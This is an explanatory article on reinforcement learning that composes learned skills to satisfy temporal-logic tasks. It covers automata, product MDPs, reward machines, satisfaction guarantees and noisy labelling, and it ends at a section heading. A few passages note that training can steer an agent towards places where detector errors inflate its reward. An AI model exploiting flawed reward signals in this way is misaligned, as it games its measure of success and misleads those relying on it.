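# Composing learned skills to satisfy temporal-logic tasks and safety constraints

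## Skills, temporal-logic specifications and what a satisfaction guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Training is slow, and an agent trained for one task is usually of little use for another. The agent can instead learn short behaviours, or skills, such as driving to a button, and later combine them to perform longer tasks that it never trained on. To specify these longer tasks precisely, many researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events in time. Amir Pnueli proposed its linear form in 1977 for verifying computer systems.

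Each run of the agent either satisfies a temporal-logic formula or violates it. We can therefore talk about the probability that the agent does the task correctly, and sometimes prove a bound on it, whereas a hand-written reward gives only a score. The cleanest theorems assume perfect skills and a deterministic environment, but learned skills on a physical robot meet neither condition.

### The environment and the skill

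The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The agent also receives a reward R(s, a, s′) at each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35.

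The action-value function of a policy, or Q-function, gives the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The best achievable one, Q∗, satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. An agent that has Q∗ acts optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the textbook form of Q-learning, which estimates Q∗ from experience. After each step, the algorithm shifts its estimate for (s, a) a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimated value at the next state. A skill is a policy learned in this or a similar way for one short-term goal, or the value function behind that policy.

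*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated robot in Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. The robot moves in an arena with red cylinders, green buttons and blue regions. At each step it receives 60 sensor readings, including joint velocities and distances to nearby objects, and chooses a direction and a force. Its task is to reach a button, then a cylinder, and never to enter a blue region. The robot may already have one skill for going to a button and another for going to a cylinder. Running the two in turn is not enough, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out, because either skill will take the robot straight through any blue region in its path.

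### Writing the task as a formula

Temporal-logic formulas are written in terms of propositions, but the robot's state is a list of 60 numbers. The labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there. In the example, the propositions are "button", "cylinder" and "blue", and each is true when the robot is within one metre of the corresponding place. A run of the robot then becomes a sequence of labels, where each label is the set of propositions true at that step.

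*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes the labelling function as a classifier. This fits real robots, where the function is perception software and can be wrong. A proof that a run satisfies the formula is only about the labels, so if the sensors miss a blue region, a run can satisfy a formula that forbids blue regions even though the robot has entered one.

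Linear temporal logic, or LTL, takes the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) and adds four operators about time:

- X φ, "next": φ is true at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that.

The last is the most general of the three that look beyond the next step, since F φ is shorthand for "true U φ" and G φ for "¬F ¬φ". The robot's task is

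F(button ∧ X F cylinder) ∧ G ¬blue

and it reads most easily from the inside out. "X F cylinder" holds at a step if the robot is at a cylinder at some strictly later step. "Button ∧ X F cylinder" holds at a step if the robot is also at a button at that moment. The outer F requires one such step somewhere in the run. The second half, G ¬blue, is the avoidance clause.

Suppose a run has no true propositions at step 0, "button" at step 1, none at step 2, "cylinder" at step 3 and none afterwards. The robot is at a cylinder at step 3, so F cylinder holds at step 2 and X F cylinder holds at step 1. The robot is also at a button at step 1, so the bracket is true there and the outer F is true of the run. "Blue" is never true, so G ¬blue holds as well and the run satisfies the whole formula. If the robot were in a blue region at step 2, the first half of the formula would still hold, but the run would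 violate G ¬blue whatever the robot did afterwards.

Formulas often allow more than their designers intended. A robot that touches a cylinder, then a button, then a cylinder again satisfies this formula, since nothing in it forbids an early visit to a cylinder. A designer who wants the strict order must add "¬cylinder U button". If a button and a cylinder stand close together, both propositions can be true at the same step, and without the X that step would complete the task. With the X, the robot must be at a cylinder at some later step, though it could satisfy this by standing still for one step.

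### From formula to automaton

An agent has to act before its run is complete, so it can't easily check a formula against the whole run. The standard solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as labels arrive. Software does this translation, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a tool named Spot. Four states are enough for the example.

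| State | Progress so far | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No button yet | To Halfway on reaching a button outside blue; to Failed on entering blue |
| Halfway | Button reached, cylinder still to come | To Done on reaching a cylinder outside blue; to Failed on entering blue |
| Done | Button and cylinder reached in order | To Failed on entering blue |
| Failed | The robot has entered blue | Nowhere |

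Any other label leaves the state unchanged. The first run above goes from Start to Halfway at step 1 and to Done at step 3, where it stays. The second goes from Halfway to Failed at step 2. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches Done and stays there.

The automaton is small because the task is simple, but automata for other tasks can be much larger. For LTL interpreted over finite runs, *DeepDFA* (2026) cites a worst case in which the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but adds that it is often quite small in practice.

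### The product MDP

Which way a robot standing between a button and a cylinder should go depends on whether it has already been to the button. Its sensors may read the same in both cases, so a policy that looks only at the environment state cannot choose correctly in both. The policy must also use the automaton's state, which records whether the robot has been to the button.

Each state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q a state of the automaton. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton moves to the state its rules give for q and the label of s′. The automaton adds no randomness, so every path keeps the probability it had in the original environment. However, the product is larger than the environment; with four automaton states, it has four times as many states.

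If the task counts as finished once the automaton reaches Done, maximising the probability of satisfying the formula is the same as maximising the probability of reaching a pair whose second half is Done. This is an ordinary reachability problem. When the transition probabilities are known, value iteration solves it by repeatedly applying an equation much like Bellman's until the values settle. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) explains that the resulting policy depends only on the current pair, so in the original environment it has one mode for each automaton state.

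Running the product of the environment and the automaton doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) show that one can simulate the product by running a simulator of the environment and updating the automaton at each step. A learning algorithm can therefore train directly on the product, given a reward for progress, and reward machines are one way to supply that reward.

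### What a finite run can settle

Robots produce finite runs, while LTL formulas are about infinite ones. How much this hurts depends on the formula.

A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, which is a finite beginning after which the formula is true however the run continues. *To Explore or Not to Explore* (2022) uses this definition. For example, "F button" is co-safe because the visit to the button completes a good prefix. Any formula is co-safe if "not" appears only directly in front of propositions and the only temporal operators are next, eventually and until. *Transfer Entropy in MDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) relies on this result to turn satisfaction into reachability.

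Every run that violates a safety formula has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a satisfying run. For example, "G ¬blue" is a safety formula, and the first step into blue completes the bad prefix. The automaton for a co-safe formula has an accepting state that no transition leaves, while the automaton for a safety formula has a rejecting state that no transition leaves. *LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata* (2017) builds the automaton for F(b₁ ∧ F b₂), which is similar to the first half of the robot's task, and that automaton ends in an accepting state that no transition leaves.

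A few formulas are both. "At a button now and at the next step" is settled as true or false after two steps, and Yang and colleagues call formulas with a fixed horizon like this finitary. Many others are neither. No finite run can prove or refute "G F button", which requires the robot to keep returning to a button forever, because a robot that has visited a thousand times might never return, and one that has never visited might be about to start.

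The running example is neither co-safe nor a safety formula, which is easy to miss. One step into blue proves it false. No finite run proves it true, because the robot might still enter blue next week. And a robot that wanders for ever without finding a button violates the formula without ever completing a bad prefix. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that they focus on fragments such as co-safe LTL, and yet their example contains a G. It works in their system because they make the accepting state terminal: the task ends when the automaton gets to Done, and the transition from Done to Failed disappears. What the robot then has to satisfy is

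¬blue U (button ∧ ¬blue ∧ X(¬blue U (cylinder ∧ ¬blue)))

This formula is co-safe but weaker than the original. A robot that touches the cylinder at speed and slides into a blue region one step later satisfies this formula but violates the original.

Another option is LTL on finite traces, usually written LTLf. It has the same syntax as LTL, as *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) explains, but its formulas are about finite runs. "G ¬blue" then means that the robot stays out of blue until the episode ends, and every formula is either true or false by the last step. If the episode ends the moment the robot completes the task, this reading agrees with the co-safe formula. If the episode runs on to a fixed time limit, the slide into blue still counts as a failure. In both cases the guarantee covers only the episode, so a claim that the robot stays out of blue afterwards needs a separate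 argument.

### Five strengths of guarantee

A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under that policy makes the formula true. Claims about this probability have five levels of strength.

The strongest guarantee is that every run satisfies the formula. Theorists call such an objective sure, and *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) defines this to mean that the objective must hold on all possible executions, even those of probability zero. The proof does not depend on the size of the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that can choose any possible outcome.

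Satisfaction with probability 1, or almost-sure satisfaction, is slightly weaker than sure satisfaction. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) gives an example in which each attempt to reach a certain state succeeds with probability 1/2. A controller that keeps trying reaches the state with probability 1, since the chance of n failures in a row is (1/2)^n. It does not reach the state surely, because a run in which every attempt fails is still possible. Few engineers would worry about that run, but a proof of almost-sure satisfaction does not establish sure satisfaction.

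The third kind of guarantee is a proved lower bound: the satisfaction probability is at least some stated p below 1. Proving it requires the transition probabilities, or at least reliable bounds on them. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, take the probabilities as known and compute the policy with the highest satisfaction probability. Errors in those transition probabilities lead to errors in the bound.

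When the transition probabilities are unknown, the evidence is a sample of runs, which can support only a bound with statistical confidence. The bound concerns the robot's probability of satisfying the specification, while the confidence level concerns the sample. If a fixed policy completes 300 independent runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its satisfaction probability is at least 0.99, because a policy with a lower probability would complete all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time. The corresponding guarantee for learning algorithms is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Yang and colleagues define it as returning, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable. They prove that only finitary formulas allow this in every environment from a number of samples fixed in advance. A PAC guarantee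 is also relative to the best possible policy, so if that policy succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a near-optimal one still fails at least 60 per cent of the time.

The last kind of result is a measured success rate with no error bar. Most experiments report this or something close to it. For instance, Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported average returns over 100 runs on four object-collecting tasks, with neural networks as skills. The averages were very close to optimal, though the robot sometimes failed on the two hardest tasks. Figures like these describe the runs that took place. Using them to estimate the satisfaction probability requires an assumption about how the runs were sampled and a calculation of the margin of error.

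This order ranks kinds of claim, but the value of p can matter more than the kind. A proof that the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.2 is less useful to its owner than 300 test runs without a failure. A specification can also combine different kinds of claim. Berthon and colleagues study policies that satisfy one condition surely and a second with at least a given probability. Most people would want something close to this from the robot, with no run entering blue and at least nine runs in ten reaching the cylinder.

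### Two idealisations

The cleanest theorems on composing skills assume that every skill is exactly optimal, so its value function equals Q∗ for its goal, and that transitions are deterministic, so each action in each state has a single possible outcome. Under these assumptions, a policy that never randomises produces exactly one run from each starting state, and its satisfaction probability from that state is either 0 or 1. The three proved kinds of guarantee, which are otherwise ranked, are then equivalent.

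Nangue Tasse and colleagues state the second assumption explicitly. They need it so that the policy with the highest discounted reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. When outcomes are random, the two policies can differ. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a robot that earns 1 for finishing has two routes. A gap beside a blue region takes 5 steps and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while a detour takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The expected discounted reward is 0.8 × 0.9⁵, about 0.47, for the gap and 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, for the detour, so an agent that maximises discounted reward takes the gap and fails one time in five. Alur and colleagues prove that, without knowledge of the transition probabilities, no choice of discounted rewards removes this problem in general. Without randomness the problem disappears, because only routes that complete the task earn any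 reward.

In real systems, skills are inexact and transitions are not deterministic. Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action converges to an optimal policy only in the limit of infinitely many visits to every entry, and the neural-network versions needed for large state spaces lack even that guarantee, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note. Sensors and actuators are noisy, so in the model of Ding and colleagues a single command can have several outcomes. Even slight noise can make failure likely over a long task. A robot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping into blue at each step stays out of it for 1,000 steps with probability about 0.90 and for 50,000 steps with probability below 0.01. Over an endless run, it satisfies G ¬blue with probability zero.

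## Reward machines: from a formula to a reward the agent can learn from

The product MDP has states, actions and transition probabilities but no reward, so the agent can't yet learn anything from it. A reward machine supplies the reward. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, it has five parts:

- U, a finite set of states.
- u₀, the state in U where the machine starts.
- F, a set of terminal states, any of which ends the episode.
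- δᵤ, a function that takes the current state and the current label and gives the next state.
- δᵣ, a function that takes the same two inputs and gives a number, which is the reward for that step.

The machine for the running example has the same four states as the automaton. Start and Halfway belong to U, and Done and Failed belong to F. δᵣ gives a reward of 1 for the step from Halfway to Done and 0 for every other step. Since Done ends the episode, the robot earns its reward for the co-safe version of the task.

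Reward machines can reward more than acceptance. If F is empty, the machine can reward a patrol that never ends. In the general form, each state outputs a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on how much force the robot applies. The main limit is memory, because a finite machine cannot count an unbounded number of visits. Skill machines have a similar structure, but each of their states selects a combination of skills.

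### Learning with the machine

The simplest method is to run Q-learning on the product, with a separate estimate for each combination of environment state, machine state and action. This works but is slow, because the only reward is on the step from Halfway to Done. The agent gets no positive signal until it happens to visit a button and then a cylinder without touching blue.

Plain Q-learning uses each step to learn only about the machine state the robot was in, but the same step could also be used to learn about other states. Suppose the robot is in Start and drives to a cylinder. The machine stays in Start, and Q-learning records a step with no reward. In Halfway, the same movement would have finished the task and earned 1, which we can work out by running δᵤ and δᵣ from Halfway on the same label. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) does this after every step for every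 state in U, so the learner gets one real experience and several synthetic ones. The machine has no influence on how the robot moves, so P(s′ | s, a) is the same in Start and in Halfway, and the synthetic experiences are valid. CRM needs an off-policy learner, meaning one that can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) instead splits the task into skills. For each transition of the machine, it trains an option, which is a skill with rules for where it may start and when it stops. The option for Start to Halfway may start anywhere while the machine is in Start, and it stops when the machine leaves Start. It gets a bonus if the machine has moved to Halfway and, optionally, a penalty if the machine has moved anywhere else. A higher-level policy picks the next option. Our machine has six transitions, counting the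 two that stay in place. Toro Icarte and colleagues drop the options that stay in place or lead to a bad terminal state, which leaves two options, going to a button and going to a cylinder.

HRM trains each option to finish its own stage as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next, so the whole task can take longer than necessary. Suppose one button is 5 steps from the agent and 25 from the nearest cylinder, while another is 10 steps from the agent and 5 from a cylinder. The option goes to the nearer button, and the whole task takes 30 steps instead of 15. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it chooses between transitions of the machine and both buttons cause the same transition.

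Reward shaping changes the reward but keeps the learning algorithm the same. It assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine alone. They treat the machine as a small deterministic MDP in which the agent can choose any label, use value iteration to find each state's optimal value, and set Φ to the negative of that value. With γ = 0.9, Halfway has value 1 and Start has value 0.9, so their potentials are −1 and −0.9. Terminal states have potential 0. This gives the following rewards for our machine.

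| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Start | 0 | 0.09 |
| Start to Halfway | 0 | 0 |
| Start to Failed | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay in Halfway | 0 | 0.1 |
| Halfway to Done | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway to Failed | 0 | 1 |

Shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, even though the third row gives the robot 0.9 for driving into a blue region. The added terms cancel along a run, so whatever the robot does, their discounted total is 0.9 minus a remainder that shrinks towards zero as the run goes on and is zero once the robot reaches a terminal state. A robot that waits in Start for ever, for example, collects 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 and so on, which also adds up to 0.9. Shaping can still mislead an agent early in training, because the 0.9 for entering blue arrives at once, before the agent has learned what the alternatives are worth. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that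 bad terminal states earn this bonus, but explain that they cannot remove it because the theorem behind shaping requires every terminal state to have the same potential.

### How the methods compared

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in four domains. They measured the average reward per step, normalised in the grid and ball-touching domains. The results are dated, but they show which method suits which task.

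The office world is a small grid where the agent fetches coffee and mail and must not step on decorations. Over 60 independent trials, CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. The same pattern appeared, with a wider gap, in a larger grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten tasks on ten random maps and six trials per map. Reward shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in these grids but did not help HRM.

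The water world replaces the grid with a box of moving coloured balls, which the agent must touch in a given order. Its state is continuous, so the researchers used neural networks instead of tables. CRM again reached the best policies. Shaping now lowered the performance of every method in the multi-task runs. The theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so it gives little indication of how shaping affects training with a neural network.

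The most informative pair of tasks used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 20 runs each. In one, the robot ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. CRM completed about nine laps and HRM about six, because the HRM robot reached each point at full speed and overshot, while the CRM robot had learned to brake in time. In the other, the robot ran straight through a series of markers. HRM did better here, finishing in under 90 steps, because the fastest way through one stage is also a good start to the next. CRM was unreliable, reaching the end in 120 steps in some runs. The robot rarely completes a later stage by accident in this task, so CRM's synthetic experiences contain little reward.

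CRM and HRM both need more computation per step than the plain method. Training on all ten water-world tasks took about 3 hours with the plain method, 23 with CRM and 37 with HRM. But on the lap task, the plain method did no better than a random policy even after 30 million steps, run over three days.

The measure is a poor guide to satisfaction probability. A policy that takes 104 steps when 100 would be enough scores 0.96, and a policy that takes the best route but fails one time in 25 would score about the same. These results are very different for a task with an avoidance clause.

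### What convergence does and doesn't give

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as every state-action pair keeps occurring. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning requires each experience to follow the true transition probabilities, and CRM's synthetic experiences do, because the environment's transitions don't depend on the machine state. They prove no such result for HRM, which can settle on a suboptimal policy even in the tabular case.

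Unlike the cleanest theorems on composing skills, which assume deterministic transitions, this one holds in any finite MDP. But "optimal" here means maximizing expected discounted reward, rather than the probability of satisfying the task. If p(t) is the probability that the robot first reaches Done at step t, its expected discounted reward is the sum of γᵗ · p(t) over all t, and its satisfaction probability is the sum of p(t). Only the discounted sum counts a late success for less than an early one.

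This is why the robot in the earlier example preferred the risky gap to the safe detour. The same happens with γ = 0.95 if a 10-step route succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a 30-step route always succeeds. The short route is worth 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰, about 0.54, and the long one 0.95³⁰, about 0.21, so even a fully converged learner takes the short route.

Raising γ helps in any one case. Here the long route has the higher expected return once γ²⁰ is above 0.9, which means γ above about 0.995. If the choice is between a 1 per cent risk and a 200-step detour, γ has to be above 0.99995. To set γ, the designer would need to know in advance the routes and risks that the agent is supposed to discover. Some reward schemes do recover LTL satisfaction, but only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

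Setting γ to exactly 1 creates a different problem. The expected reward then equals the satisfaction probability, but a robot standing still in a safe place can always finish later, so waiting has the same Q-value as going. A robot that picks the action with the highest Q-value may therefore wait forever. Adding a deadline to the specification fixes this. If the task must end within H steps and the state includes the number of steps left, then with γ = 1 the expected reward is exactly the probability of finishing in time, and waiting can lower that probability. The drawback is that the state space becomes up to H times larger.

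### The price of breaking the avoidance clause

With rewards of 0 and 1, every run that doesn't reach Done earns 0, so the robot earns the same for entering a blue region as for running out of time. Suppose the only remaining way to the cylinder has a 95 per cent chance of ending in blue. The learner takes it, because a 5 per cent chance of success has a higher expected reward than not trying. This is the right choice if the aim is to satisfy the whole formula, since running out of time fails the formula just as entering blue does, but it is the wrong choice if an unfinished task is better than a robot in the blue region.

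A penalty can fix this only if it is large enough. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 when a run completes a good prefix, −1 when it completes a bad prefix and 0 otherwise. In the two-route example, if every failure on the short route is an entry into blue at step 10, this penalty lowers the short route's value from 0.54 to 0.48, still far above the safe route's 0.21. The penalty would have to be about 5.4 before the robot preferred the safe route.

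A penalty of that size can stop the agent from attempting the task at all. If every route to the cylinder carries a 20 per cent risk of entering blue, the expected reward of an attempt is negative, and the best policy is to stay put. This happens because a penalty sets how many successes offset one violation, whereas a safety requirement usually means a limit on how often violations may happen.

An agent may fail to learn to avoid something for a whole task even when it has the right automaton, the right labels and a penalty for violations. Pannacci and colleagues trained agents in FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured circular zones, similar to our robot's arena. Some tasks asked for sequences of zones, and others also forbade one event throughout. Given the true labels, the agents had an average return of 0.999 on the tasks without avoidance and 0.002 on those with it. The near-zero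 return could mean either that the agents mostly ran out of time or that successes and violations cancelled out. On longer sequences with avoidance the average was −0.175, so violations outnumbered successes. The same method scored 0.992 on avoidance tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, so avoidance alone doesn't explain the poor results in FlatWorld.

### Errors in the labelling function

So far the machine has received correct labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed this too, and said that it was unrealistic for many real problems. We can bound the damage without knowing much about the errors. Take three events for a single run:

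- A: the run satisfies the formula according to the true labels.
- B: the run satisfies it according to the labels that the machine received.
- E: at least one of those labels was wrong.

If no label was wrong, the two sequences of labels are identical, and A holds exactly when B does. So whenever B happens and E doesn't, A happens too. This gives

P(A) ≥ P(B) − P(E)

The true probability of satisfying the formula is at least the probability of satisfying it according to the labels, minus the probability that the run contains at least one label error. This bound holds for any policy and any environment, even if the errors aren't independent.

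Even rare labelling errors can weaken the guarantee considerably. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of an error, independently of the others, a run of 200 steps contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, about 18 per cent. If a policy succeeds in 95 per cent of runs as labelled, its true satisfaction probability is then guaranteed to be at least only 77 per cent. The actual figure will usually be higher, since many errors are harmless. For example, a false "button" makes no difference once the machine is in Halfway.

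Errors on a real robot are rarely independent. If glare hides a blue region from the camera at one step, it probably hides it at the next. Correlated errors cluster in fewer runs, so a run is less likely to contain any error. With 200 steps and a 0.1 per cent error rate at each step, that probability is between 0.1 and 20 per cent, depending on how the errors are related. But the errors that do occur are more harmful. Suppose the robot takes ten steps to cross a blue region, and the detector misses blue 5 per cent of the time. The chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 10 trillion if the misses are independent, but 1 in 20 if they all have the same cause.

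The detector's error rate also has to be measured on the states that the policy visits. A detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate on test images may be much less accurate where the robot goes. If the reward comes from the detector, training can steer the robot towards places where the detector's errors increase the reward.

Even an accurate sensor can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee sensor in an office grid. The sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't, but only 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. By Bayes' rule, when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there is any is only 0.65, because the agent is so often in cells without coffee.

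### Acting on a belief about the machine's state

If labels can be wrong, the agent no longer knows which state the machine would be in under the true labels. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) warned that the agent's estimate of this state may rapidly diverge from the true one, since one wrong label affects every later state. A natural response is to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state, and give it to the policy as an input. After the coffee report above, for example, the belief assigns 0.35 to the state where the agent still has to fetch coffee and 0.65 to the state where it has the coffee.

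Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, treat the problem as a partially observable MDP, a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. They compare three ways of estimating the reward machine's state. The naive method treats the detector's best guess of the label at each step as correct. Independent belief updating keeps a probability distribution over the machine's states and updates it at each step, weighing every possible label by its probability. Temporal dependency modelling trains a model to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history of observations.

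Their simplest example shows how independent updating fails. A robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it digs in a cell that it thinks has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Under independent updating, its belief that it has dug up gold after k digs there is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is already 0.51 after two. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the correct belief stays at 0.3 however often the robot digs. In training, the robot with independent updating learned to dig repeatedly in the same cell. The naive robot often dug up pyrite in a nearby cell that it thought was probably gold, then went straight to the depot. With temporal dependency modelling, the robot dug in several different cells before it left.

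The same failures appeared in two larger environments with image observations. In one, the agent had only a forward-facing camera, and the task included an avoidance clause about a traffic light. The naive agent often broke this clause by reversing through the red light, because it could not see the light while reversing and its estimate never registered a violation. In the other, a kitchen-cleaning task, the agent with independent updating often stayed in the entrance hall. Each chore had a small chance of being done already, and the agent counted that chance again at every step until it was confident that the kitchen was clean.

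In all the domains that Li and colleagues tested, temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well as an agent that had the true labels. A recurrent network that ignored the machine's structure made little progress. They averaged the learning curves over eight runs, and trained the detectors for the three larger domains on 2,000 labelled episodes each. Training requires the true reward, which is not needed afterwards.

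The best method is awkward for composing skills because its model predicts the state of one particular reward machine, so each new formula needs a new model and new labelled data. A detector for "button" or "blue" can be reused in every formula that mentions a button or a blue region, but the two methods that use such detectors are also the ones that can go badly wrong when errors are correlated.

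### Learning the machine from noisy labels

In the work described so far, the designer supplies the reward machine. An agent can also learn it from experience by looking for a small machine that explains which runs succeeded and which failed. Wrong labels make this harder because one false detection can make a correct machine look wrong.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) handles imperfect perception by tracking the probability that each proposition is true while learning the reward machine. However, its main theorem assumes that the estimated labelling function matches the true one. Learning a reward machine with more than seven states took an unreasonable amount of computing time.

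*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method that doesn't require the labels to become correct. It turns each noisy run into ten plausible label sequences by sampling each proposition according to its probability. A logic-learning program then looks for the machine with the lowest total penalty, which increases with the machine's complexity and with each sequence it fails to explain. Sequences that come up often in the sampling carry a larger penalty, so the program can treat a rare one as noise. The agent trains with this machine, and the program learns a new one when the machine's estimates at the end of episodes differ too much from the actual outcomes.

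The 2026 experiments used three office tasks and three water-world tasks, with sensor confidence at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written machine, but took longer to train. The one clear drop was on the hardest office task at 0.8, which the researchers attributed to one difficult random seed. An older method that assumes labels are correct did well on the office tasks without noise but worse with it. The agent's moves in the office grid always have their intended effect, so the office results test noisy perception but not random transitions.

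A reward machine that specifies the task correctly is not always the best one to use with noisy sensors. When Parac and colleagues made all three relevant sensors noisy, the agent with the learned machine did better than the one with the correct machine. At every step there was a small chance that the coffee and office sensors would both fire falsely, which takes the correct machine straight to acceptance. The belief in acceptance therefore rose over time, and the system ended the episode once the belief in a terminal state reached one half. If 0.5 per cent of the remaining belief shifted to acceptance at each step, the episode would end after 139 steps, in a task that allows 500. The learned machine's structure made this shift slower.

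Prob-IRM is limited by its need to know for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, which the researchers suggest a human supervisor could provide. It also updates the belief as if errors at different steps were independent, the assumption that misled the digging robot. Because Prob-IRM rewards the agent for increases in its belief that it has finished, the agent has a reason to exploit any such mistake. In one test, the researchers replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, whose errors tend to repeat in similar situations. Both the learned machine and the correct one then led to suboptimal policies. Correlated errors may be part of the reason, though the test doesn't isolate their effect.

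### Learning the labels together with the policy

Pannacci and colleagues instead give the agent the formula and have it learn the labelling function, a problem known as symbol grounding. The agent sees only images and, at the end of a run, a reward of 1, −1 or 0, so it must work out for itself which images show a button.

The solution is to make the machine differentiable. A neural network turns each image into a probability for each proposition, and a probabilistic version of the machine uses these probabilities to predict the reward at each step. If the prediction differs from the actual reward, the error passes back through the machine's transitions and updates the network's weights, while the machine stays fixed. For instance, from a run that ended in −1, the network can learn that some image along the way must have shown the forbidden event.

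One task is often not enough to identify the symbols. If the only task were "reach a button or a cylinder", a network that swapped the two names would still predict every reward correctly. Pannacci and colleagues train on 10,000 formulas, so a swap that fits one formula will usually fail on another. They also assume that exactly one proposition is true at each step, and make sure the zones in FlatWorld don't overlap.

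In the Minecraft-like grid, the agent that learned its labels had an average return of 0.990 on avoidance tasks, compared with 0.992 for an agent given the true labels. On sequences longer than those in training, it scored 0.767 and the agent with the true labels scored 0.745. The network learned the labels within the first million frames, about 5 per cent of training. It learned faster on avoidance tasks because violations produce a reward signal early, while a task without avoidance gives no signal until the agent completes the whole formula.

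The FlatWorld results show how pessimistic the bound on label errors can be. The network labelled more than 95 per cent of observations correctly. With independent errors at 5 per cent, a 200-step run would almost certainly contain one, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Yet on tasks without avoidance the agent scored 0.999, the same as with true labels. The hard part of labelling in this environment was judging whether the agent was close enough to a zone to count as inside it. An error at the edge may delay an agent trying to reach the zone by only a step or two, since it is already heading there. Such errors could matter more when the agent must stay out, because crossing the edge is the violation. The FlatWorld results don't show how much more, because the agents failed the avoidance tasks even with perfect labels.

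## Combining skills with and, or and not

An agent can reuse HRM's options in new tasks, but an option for going to a button is little help when the next task requires going to a button outside the blue regions. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) shows how to build such a skill by simple arithmetic on the value functions of skills the agent already has. Researchers call this zero-shot composition because the agent does no further learning.

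The operators only describe where a run ends. "Button and cylinder" means stopping at a place that has both, or F(button ∧ cylinder) in temporal logic. This is harder to satisfy than F button ∧ F cylinder, which the robot can satisfy by visiting one and then the other. "Not blue" means stopping outside the blue regions, though the robot may drive through one on the way. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the algebra as a tool for shortest-path reachability problems. The operators aren't enough for avoidance clauses, so skill primitives also record the constraints that the robot has broken.

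### Why the minimum of two ordinary value functions fails

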